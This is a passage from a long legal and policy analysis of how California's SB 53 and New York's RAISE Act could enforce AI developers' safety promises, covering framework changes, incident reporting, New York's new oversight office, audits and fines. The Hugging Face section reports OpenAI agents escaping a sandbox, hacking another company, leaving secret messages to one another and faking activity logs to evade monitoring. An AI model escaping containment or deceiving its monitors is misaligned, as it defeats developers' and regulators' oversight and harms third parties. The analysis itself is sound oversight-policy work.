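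**The company drops the promise on the day of the release.** If it adopts the new framework before releasing the model, it is in the same position as if it had made the change five days earlier. If it releases the model first, it has broken the old framework. The case could depend on board minutes and the time stamps on internal messages.

**The company drops the promise after the release.** The company releases the model on 15 March and removes the promise from its framework on 20 March. It broke its framework on 15 March, and neither law allows a later change to undo that. But the company could argue that any violation ended on 20 March, because keeping the model on sale no longer contradicted the framework. A company that realises it has broken a promise therefore has a reason to delete the promise quickly.

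The results are the same in California and New York, so New York's law does not stop a developer that rewrites its framework before departing from the old version. New York's requirement of detail would limit how vague the new framework could be, but a full description of how executives weigh the risks before a launch would probably satisfy it.

A developer could make its promise harder to withdraw by writing into its statutory framework that no weakening takes effect until 90 days after publication. Because both laws require a developer to comply with its framework, it would have to follow that rule even when deleting the rule itself. In the example, a company that published its change on 10 March would have to wait until 8 June to release the model. Neither law requires such a clause, and a company worried about its competitors has a reason not to write one.

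### Whether having to explain a change restrains it

The argument for the 30-day rule is that having to explain a change publicly makes it harder for a company to drop a promise. Employees, customers and journalists can compare the company's reasons with what it said before. For example, a company that says it is dropping a safeguard because a rival is about to launch has admitted that it put competition ahead of the safeguard.

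The company also can't safely invent a better reason for the change, because its justification is a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the ban on false statements covers those. If the company cites new safety research while its employees discuss only the rival's launch date in internal messages, an attorney general could sue over the justification even though the change itself was lawful. The risk of such a lawsuit may be the strongest legal restraint in the amendment rule.

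Anthropic's February rewrite suggests that explanation alone does little to restrain a developer. The company explained its changes in more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count, and still withdrew the promise. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and Anthropic's account failed to identify 27 of them, even in general terms. One of those 27 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

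Other developers' explanations have similar gaps. Zhu examined eight revisions for which developers had given some account of what they changed. The revisions contained 392 material changes. The developers did not mention 30% of them, and for another 34% they named the type of commitment affected but not how it had changed. They fully identified strengthened commitments more often than weakened ones, though the difference nearly disappears if partial mentions count.

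Zhu found no improvement after SB 53 took effect. The share of changes that developers did not fully identify was 60% in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. This is weak evidence about the law because it covers only eight revisions, and one of the later ones is Anthropic's rewrite of a policy that it considers outside the statute. Claude models also did much of the coding, and no independent human coder checked it.

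xAI's revision of its framework on 30 June 2026 may be a more direct test of the 30-day rule. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published explanation for any of them. If this document is xAI's framework under California's law, the company had until 30 July to publish a justification. It may have published one that Zhu missed. If it didn't publish one, California could prove the violation from the public record, without having to argue over what a promise meant. From January, New York could bring the same kind of claim over a later revision.

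Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. Publishing a marked-up comparison of the two versions would mostly meet this requirement. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its smaller revisions, but did not for the February rewrite. New York could have required such a list when it amended the RAISE Act, but it kept California's requirement that developers justify their changes.

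### Whether the laws discourage firm promises

The duty to comply already gives a company a reason to leave firm promises out of its framework. The 30-day rule adds another, because the company has to explain why it withdrew a promise. The company can instead make the promise in a voluntary policy, where it earns some goodwill and probably falls outside the duty to comply.

New York's law could give developers more reason to leave firm promises out of their frameworks, because it adds another possible fine for breaking such a promise but no penalty for omitting it.

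Some recent changes fit this account. xAI's previous framework allowed deployment only if a model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June 2026 revision replaced that number with general criteria for acceptable risk. Meta's 2026 revision changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. Meta still has to show that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level, but it now has more discretion to decide that they do.

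However, developers were writing vague frameworks before either law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Anthropic had also softened its own pause commitment in October 2024, when neither state had such a law.

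Zhu's figures also show no sign that weakening has sped up. Before January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. Anthropic attributed its February change to competition, which would push companies in the same direction without any law.

The legal risk probably has a small effect on what developers promise, particularly because Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. The effect would be hard to measure because published frameworks do not show the promises that lawyers removed from earlier drafts.

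## How each state would learn that a promise had been broken

A state cannot sue over a broken promise it doesn't know about. When the developer in the earlier example releases its model on 15 March, the public doesn't know that outside experts got past the safeguards two weeks before.

New York's most visible change to California's text is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. An attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 gives some idea of how much difference those 12 days can make.

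### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

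By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. METR, a research non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident

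California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53, concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said so at a legislative hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

He was plainly right about most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents, but the clauses on loss of control and on model weights require a death or injury, and none is known. Nothing made public suggests damage near the $1 billion that would make the attack a catastrophe.

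The clause on deception is harder to rule out. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Mission Local, drawing on METR's report, says the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A developer relies on such logs to monitor its agents, so faking them looks like a deceptive way to get around that monitoring.

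The clause exempts behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exemption as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to escape its controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and built the sandbox to keep the models in. An April test of Anthropic's Mythos model, which KQED also describes, comes closer to the exemption because a researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. OpenAI could reply that any hacking test elicits efforts to get round controls, but on that reading almost nothing a model did during a security test would be reportable.

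A state would have more trouble proving that the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could argue that unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control are both on the statutory list of ways a catastrophe might happen, and that these agents did both at once. OpenAI could answer that agents looking for test answers are far from causing a billion dollars in damage.

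The clause seems to fit the facts better than Snow's answer implied. He spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the deception. New York copied the clause, and from January its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), the office in the Department of Financial Services that implements the RAISE Act, will have to interpret it. DIGIT need not agree with California's interpretation.

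### Three days or fifteen

If the attack qualified and the reporting deadlines ran from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due in New York on 23 July and in California on 4 August.

The starting date is open to argument. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal finding, but the 72 hours don't start until it learns the facts. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The 72 hours may have started well before 20 July if OpenAI ignored the signs, but probably not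 if it missed them. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore get longer to report than one with good monitoring.

There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an incident report with OES, but it could have filed one without the public knowing, because both states exempt these reports from public records requests. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Under OES's reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to file.

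The shorter deadline would not have helped New York here, because OpenAI announced its role two days before the 72 hours would have run out. It would help more with an incident that a company wanted to keep quiet, if the incident met the definition. In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and Reuters revealed the company's role only in September. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

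### A broken promise that hurts nobody

The release in the biological weapons example would not be a critical safety incident, so it would not trigger either state's reporting deadline. The company has put a dangerous model on sale after promising not to, but nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone, its weights are secure, and it has not deceived its developer. If a customer used the model to make a weapon a year later, New York would learn of it up to 12 days sooner than California, but by then it would be far too late for the pause to help.

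Even a prompt report might not reveal a broken promise. New York's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it need not cover whether the developer followed its framework. An official reading about an escaped model would have to think to check the framework for a relevant promise, and then ask the company for evidence.

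New York's faster deadline could help with one kind of pause commitment. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training any model that it catches deceiving its monitors. If it catches one, and the deception shows enough added risk, the developer must report it to New York within 72 hours. DIGIT would then know that the condition for a pause had been met, and could ask whether training had stopped early enough for a pause to matter. In California, the developer could keep training the model for two weeks before anyone in government knew to ask.

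Many failures of control will fall outside the definition. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that even its subpoenas yielded few details, producing mostly public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI disputes that it was unhelpful. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

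California may widen its definition of a reportable incident. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. The recommendations he released on 18 November include broader incident reporting. If California acts on them and New York keeps the definition it copied, California will hear about more incidents, though New York will have the shorter deadline, unless DIGIT uses its rulemaking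 power to widen New York's definition as well.

### What developers must disclose when nothing has gone wrong

Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This matters for promises to pause training, because a company may use a model extensively in its own research long before releasing it, if it ever does.

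OpenAI has promised to halt development of any model it rates Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Suppose a court treated that promise as part of the company's statutory framework. If one quarter's summary reported that OpenAI had rated an internal model Critical, and the next described a more capable version of it, an official could ask what safeguards OpenAI had specified in between. Because neither summary would have to mention the promise, the official would need to know the framework well enough to see the connection.

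The default schedule in both states is every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule "specified by the large frontier developer" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). In New York the developer can only request a different schedule, and DIGIT has to agree. A company that wanted to report once a year could announce this in California and defend it as reasonable, but it would need DIGIT's permission in New York. An annual summary might describe a model that the company had stopped using months earlier, so New York's approval requirement, though a small change in wording, could help an investigator more than the faster incident deadline.

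The summaries go to the administering office, and someone has to pass them to the lawyers who can sue. New York requires DIGIT to consider sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate", but doesn't require it to send them. When deciding what to share, California's officials "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's "may consider" those risks, so DIGIT has more freedom to share what it receives.

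The public will see little of this, because both states treat the summaries as confidential, although New York's exemption from public records requests cites the wrong section of its own law, apparently because the drafters copied California's cross-reference. New York's annual incident reports, which begin in 2028, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

Transparency reports are the best official source for checking a promise about release, because a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results there by the day it deploys a new model. In the biological weapons example, those assessments include the expert test. If the company reported honestly, anyone could read that the experts had got past the safeguards and compare that with the promise. Leaving the result out would probably break the reporting duty, and claiming that the safeguards had held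 would break the ban on false statements.

The company might be able to redact the result. Both laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a company might well say that describing how its safeguards failed would help people who want to build weapons. It would have to explain the redaction as far as those concerns allowed and keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general could ask for that version, but would have reason to only if something else had raised suspicion.

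Transparency reports would not reveal a broken promise to stop training, because no report is due until the developer deploys the model. The reporting duties are the same in both states, so New York adds a second set of officials who might read the reports, but the reports give them no new information.

Developers also may not be doing what California already requires. SB 53 had been in force for seven months when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

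### Employees and other witnesses

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both states. Hugging Face could have reported the attack, which it knew about before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. But a victim may not know whose model attacked it, and a customer who buys the model in the biological weapons example could not know about the failed test. New York's office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

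The people most likely to know about a harmless breach are the developer's own employees, including those who ran the test, read the result, and approved the launch anyway. When California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that enforcement would depend on whistleblowers and incident reports. A broken promise that injures nobody may not lead to an incident report, so the state would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers to learn of it.

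SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors and other outside collaborators. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling California's Attorney General that it has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that employees whose rights are violated can sue and recover their legal fees. Large developers must also maintain a channel for anonymous internal reports.

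The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Its sponsor's office relied instead on New York's general labour law. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects employees who report to a public body conduct that they reasonably believe to be illegal, which from January will include a developer breaking its safety framework. The section covers staff in any role, former employees and many independent contractors, so it would protect an engineer who saw the test result by chance. Its main drawback is that an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to the state, with exceptions such as a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. It also does not require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

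Where an employee works may matter more than these differences. A safety researcher in San Francisco could answer the call for tips that New York's Attorney General issued in September 2026, but would probably have to rely on California law if the company retaliated. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but does not mention officials in other states. California's general whistleblower law might cover reports to those officials. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the researcher to go to California's Attorney General first, and New York might then hear about the breach only if California shared the tip or sued.

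### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, a method that does not depend on anyone's willingness to come forward. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

In the biological weapons example, an auditor would take the promise from the framework, ask for the experts' results and compare their date with the launch date. The auditor could find a violation even if nobody had been hurt. An annual audit would come too late to enforce the pause, since a release in March might go unnoticed until the following year. But a developer deciding whether to break its promise would have to expect an audit. If audits raised the chance of a successful case from one in ten to one in two, the expected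 fine would be five times as large even if the maximum fine stayed the same.

New York may get part of that benefit without changing its law, because the same few companies will probably be covered by all three states' laws. How much it gets depends on what Illinois publishes or shares. If New York had its own audit clause, it would have a right to the findings and could fine a company that failed to deliver them. The audits would also continue if Illinois repealed its law or a court struck it down. The original RAISE bill had such a clause.

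The main objection to requiring audits, which the Consumer Technology Association raised in New York, is that too few competent auditors exist. One version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols, with a delay to let the "nascent industry" of auditors grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the requirement, which would have started in 2030, to address opposition concerns, according to a later analysis from the same committee.

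The objection is becoming somewhat weaker. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has since passed one law setting up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and another creating a state register of AI auditors. Newsom's November recommendations go further, calling for mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment. OpenAI has also backed the Illinois law, according to The Next Web, so at least one large developer seems willing to accept audits.

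Another complaint about tighter oversight is its cost. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the monitoring rules OpenAI wanted would burden smaller developers most and might protect established ones from competition. Audits could have a similar effect, but an audit clause that applied only above New York's $500 million revenue threshold would spare most of the companies he had in mind.

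Control over what the auditor may examine is a more serious problem. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. They produced detailed findings about the agents but very little about the company's decisions. A voluntary investigation can have whatever limits the company and the researchers accept. A statutory audit of a pause commitment would need access to records of the decision to go ahead, including executives' messages and meeting minutes.

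An audit also can't be stricter than the framework it tests. An auditor can check whether outside experts failed to get past a model's safeguards, but if the developer has promised only a "holistic judgment" about risk, the auditor can check only that the developer made one.

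## What New York's new office can and cannot do

When the developer in the biological weapons example releases its model in March 2027, DIGIT is the part of New York's government most likely to notice. If its staff conclude that the developer has broken its promise, they can ask it for an explanation and pass what they know to the Attorney General. They can't fine the developer for the breach or order it to withdraw the model.

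### A small office in a financial regulator

The RAISE Act calls for an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) but does not name it. Governor Hochul gave it a name and a much wider role in January 2026. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) says the office would coordinate state policy on online safety, social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing. Asrow (2026), the department's acting superintendent, called it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*. That sounds more independent than the office described in the act, which reports to the superintendent. Either way, the office may have to divide its attention between frontier AI and other subjects.

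Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman oversees the rollout of the RAISE Act. He used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham Law School. His background suits a law that mostly requires companies to do what their own documents say, but is less obviously suited to judging the quality of a test for biological weapons capability. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that more full-time staff would follow within weeks or months.

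The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the act, including money for IT systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The administration had not said how many people the office would eventually employ.

### Registration that resembles a licence

In November 2026 the state opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January. Section 1428 of the amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) backs this requirement by barring a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or any material information in the statement changes.

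The statement's required contents have little to do with safety. A developer must give its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company need only name holders of 50% or more. The contacts are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, but the act does not explicitly require the company to answer them.

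A licensing authority can usually refuse applicants that do not meet its standards and revoke the licences of firms that later break the rules. Article 44-B gives DIGIT no express power to refuse or revoke a filing because a framework is weak or because the developer broke it. DIGIT could probably send back an incomplete form. But if the developer in the example had completed the form and paid its share, its registration would remain valid after it broke its promise.

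DIGIT's own penalties are also limited to registration. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file a statement or correct a false one, plus an amount equal to any assessment owed. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of any covered company's revenue.

Refusing to register could still cost a large developer more than the daily penalty. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" required by the act, and a disclosure statement seems to be such a document. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* correctly treats these fines as distinct from the daily penalty, but a developer could face both, because section 1428 makes the daily penalty additional to any other penalty under the article. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that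 the state may take action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to give details.

The assessment will probably cost most developers more than the penalties. DFS divides the cost of administering the act among them in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $10.4 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, more than twice the maximum fine for a first violation. A company owes the assessment whether or not it keeps its promises, so the charge does not directly make those promises more binding.

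Assessments on developers pay for the staff who might discover a breach. The New York Department of Financial Services has told legislators that assessments on the firms it regulates cover its whole budget, with nothing from the state's general fund. DIGIT, the department's new office, should therefore be somewhat safer from budget cuts than an agency that relies on taxes. In a December 2025 announcement, reposted by EIN Presswire, the governor promised that the office "will assess large frontier developers", which suggests an evaluation of their safety. The act itself requires the state to assess developers only in the sense of billing them.

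Registration also settles who is covered. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and California has no equivalent. A company on the list would struggle to argue later that it was not a large frontier developer, and anyone can check whether each listed company has published a framework.

### Why DFS's powers over banks do not carry over

DFS is a powerful regulator in finance, its usual field. It says it oversees more than 3,000 financial institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. Asrow ran its research and innovation division, which licenses and supervises cryptocurrency companies. She told legislators that during that time the department tripled its cryptocurrency staff and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions.

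The closest parallel to the RAISE Act is the cybersecurity regulation of the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), known as Part 500. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to write down how they protect their systems and to follow what they have written. DFS can examine a bank's records to see whether it has done so. When DFS finds failures, it often settles through a consent order, in which the firm typically accepts a penalty and agrees to changes. It lists such orders with Robinhood Crypto, the vision insurer EyeMed and the cruise company Carnival, among others. Carnival, which was subject to the regulation because it held licences to sell insurance, paid $5 million in 2022 and gave up those licences.

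An AI developer that broke its framework would not face comparable enforcement from DIGIT. Part 500 has no penalties of its own, so the superintendent enforces it through her powers under other statutes, chiefly the Banking Law, the Insurance Law and the Financial Services Law. Part 500 applies only to firms that need authorisation under those three laws. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and registering under it does not make OpenAI or Anthropic a DFS licensee. Article 44-B contains no power to examine a developer's records or interview its staff.

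DFS could argue that the superintendent's general investigative powers extend to any law her department administers. A developer would probably contest the first subpoena. It could point out that the legislature gave the office a specific and rather small penalty for registration failures and left breaches of frameworks to the Attorney General, which would be odd if the office already had a bank regulator's powers. The law firm Davis Polk also reads the act as dividing enforcement by provision between the office and the Attorney General.

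The department's May 2026 guidance on frontier AI is about how banks should defend themselves against attackers who use powerful models. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), it recommends that financial firms flag suspicious activity promptly and check whether their alert systems can handle heightened threats. The guidance doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't address when a developer should release a powerful model.

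### Rules that DIGIT could write

DIGIT could borrow one requirement from Part 500. Every year, a financial firm's most senior executive and its head of information security must sign either a certification that the firm materially complied with the regulation or an acknowledgement that it did not.

Section 1429 would probably allow a version of this for AI developers. It authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Its examples include providing follow-up information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could probably impose such requirements, though a developer might object that "may consider" is weaker than "may adopt", because there would be little point in letting it consider requirements that it could never impose.

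Suppose DIGIT required each developer, on the day it released a model, to list every condition its framework sets for release and state whether it had met each one. The company in the example would have to disclose its breach or violate the ban on false statements. The act already requires a transparency report to summarise the steps a developer took to fulfil its framework, but a summary can leave it unclear whether the developer met a particular condition. This rule could do more to make a pause commitment binding than anything now in New York's text. It would not help where a framework sets no firm conditions, and it would give developers another reason to write such a framework.

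A rule requiring developers to send in every version of their frameworks would be easier to defend, because the act mentions it. The rule would also give DIGIT its own dated copies, which would help when a developer has taken old versions offline, as Anthropic has.

DIGIT could also widen incident reporting by creating a separate duty to report failures of control that fall short of the act's definition of a critical safety incident, though it can't change the definition itself. The more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing might then be reportable in New York even if none met that definition.

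Spangler reports that Hochul said in September the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Under section 1429, DIGIT could plausibly ask developers to report whether they can shut a model down. But the section refers to reporting and publication, which offers much less support for ordering developers to build a shutdown mechanism or other safeguards.

There is no public sign that DIGIT has proposed or adopted any rule under section 1429. DFS has issued guidance. According to National Law Review, it makes the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use due within 30 days of the quarter's end. Guidance shows how the department reads the law but does not bind companies as a regulation would. New York normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in December 2026 could not take effect before February 2027 under the ordinary process.

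### How far a rule on dropped promises could go

The most valuable rule for pause commitments would require developers to give notice before dropping one. In the earlier timeline, the company removes its promise on 10 March, releases the model on 15 March and does not have to publish the new framework until 9 April.

DIGIT could require the company to notify it, in confidence, before the new framework takes effect. Officials would then know about the change by 10 March and have five days to ask questions, but they could not delay the release. The company might object that the legislature gave it 30 days. DIGIT probably has the better argument, because the 30 days apply to publication and section 1429 expressly provides for additional reporting.

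A more ambitious rule would keep the old framework in force until 30 days after the notice. If the company gave notice on 10 March, its promise would bind it until 9 April, and releasing the model on 15 March would be a breach that the Attorney General could take to court. The promise would be considerably harder to abandon. But the rule would also go beyond reporting, because it would delay a business decision that the act leaves to the developer.

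New York's courts have struck down regulations for going too far in this way. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court rejected a ban on smoking in many indoor public places, which a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on one. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, and it counted the legislature's failed attempts against the council.

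A developer challenging the waiting period would argue that legislators had considered how frameworks should change and had chosen to have developers publish changes after making them. DIGIT would answer that a duty to comply with a framework means little if a company can rewrite it just before a launch. The developer seems more likely to win, mainly because section 1429 describes its additional requirements as reporting and publication requirements.

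DIGIT would be in a much weaker legal position if it required every framework to contain a pause commitment, or barred the release of unreasonably risky models. The legislature passed a ban on such releases in June 2025 and then repealed it, which is a clearer sign of legislative intent than the failed smoking bills were. Compulsory audits would face a similar objection, because legislators removed them from the bill before passing it.

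DIGIT might try to use registration instead. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a developer has to renew it whenever that information materially changes. If DIGIT required a list of pause commitments, a developer that dropped one would have to file a new statement and could not lawfully deploy the model in New York until it did. A court might find safety promises out of place on a form otherwise limited to names, owners and contacts. Even if the court allowed it, the developer could change its framework, file the new statement and release the model on the same day, though the state would learn of the change well before the 30 days were up.

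At the end of October, Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the act in the Senate, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill for stronger powers known as RAISE Act 2.0, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and the Attorney General could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities. With these powers, New York could slow down a developer that had never promised to pause.

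Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who risk their careers by speaking out. He wants examiners with enough technical knowledge to stop companies from "being able to run circles around them". A developer challenging an ambitious DIGIT rule could cite the bill as evidence that the office lacks such powers today, though courts usually give little weight to unpassed bills.

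### How California divides the work

California has no single counterpart to DIGIT. OES receives incident reports and the summaries of internal risks. The Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions each year and recommends changes to the legislature. The Attorney General brings lawsuits. None of the three registers developers or charges them for the cost of oversight.

SB 53 also gives no agency a general power to add reporting duties. OES, like DIGIT, can make a rule accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but that lets developers substitute one duty for another. California would probably need a new law to require developers to give notice before dropping a promise, whereas New York could try a regulation first. This may turn out to be the most important difference between the two statutes, although its value depends on DIGIT, which has barely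 started hiring.

Concentrating registration, rulemaking and review of reports in DIGIT also means that all three could weaken if a future governor lost interest in the office. The Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, could still sue, but would have less information.

### What the Binghamton centre can test

DIGIT will have outside scientific help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul launched on 10 November at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). When she first announced the centre in January, SUNY (2026) described its funding as $30 million from donors led by Binghamton alumnus Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names the interim directors as Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees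 research at Columbia University. The centre will draw on about 80 experts and the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with roughly $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment.

Some of this work is long-term research. Morrisett told CBS News that the centre could study how to use formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as intended, to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). CBS News also reports that researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them.

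The centre will also help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers. The act requires companies only to publish their frameworks, so "submit" may be a loose description, or DIGIT may plan to ask for copies. The centre's experts could be a real help in judging whether frameworks describe safeguards "in detail", as the act requires. A biologist, for example, is better placed than a lawyer to notice that a framework leaves out an important test. The centre's opinion would not bind a developer, but the Attorney General could use its researchers' analysis in deciding whether to sue.

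Access is the main limit on the centre's testing. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. The RAISE Act does not mention the centre or give it a right to a developer's records. DIGIT must also restrict reports about internal use to "personnel authorized to know the information", so it would have to decide whether academics from several universities qualify.

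In the biological weapons example, the centre could start testing on 15 March, when the model goes on sale. If its researchers got past the safeguards within a few days, the Attorney General would have a good reason to ask for the results of the company's earlier test, although this would not prove that the company's own experts had got past them before the release. Customers would already be using the model by then, but the centre would need the company's permission to test it sooner.

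## What the fines amount to

If New York's Attorney General sued the developer in the biological weapons example and won, the court could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in that much every six and a half minutes at its latest reported rate of revenue.

### The ceilings in the two states

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law in both states, but neither state can fine it under either clause.

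A company can owe fines to both states for the same release. The New York State Senate's text makes the act's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, and California's penalty clause does not reduce a fine to account for one paid elsewhere. A first breach could therefore cost up to $2 million and a repeat up to $4 million, compared with $1 million for either under California's law alone.

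These are upper limits, because both laws tie the fine to the severity of the violation. Neither law specifies whether severity means the harm done or the risk taken. Nobody has been hurt in the example, so a court that looked at harm might impose a small fine, while one that looked at risk could treat releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons as about as severe as a violation can be.

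### One violation or several

Neither statute defines a violation, so a court would have to decide what to count. Suppose the company releases its model in two sizes on 15 March and deletes its promise on 20 March, after five days of sales. Suppose it has also ignored three sentences in its framework: the one about outside experts, one requiring its safety committee to approve the launch, and one requiring a second round of tests after any failure.

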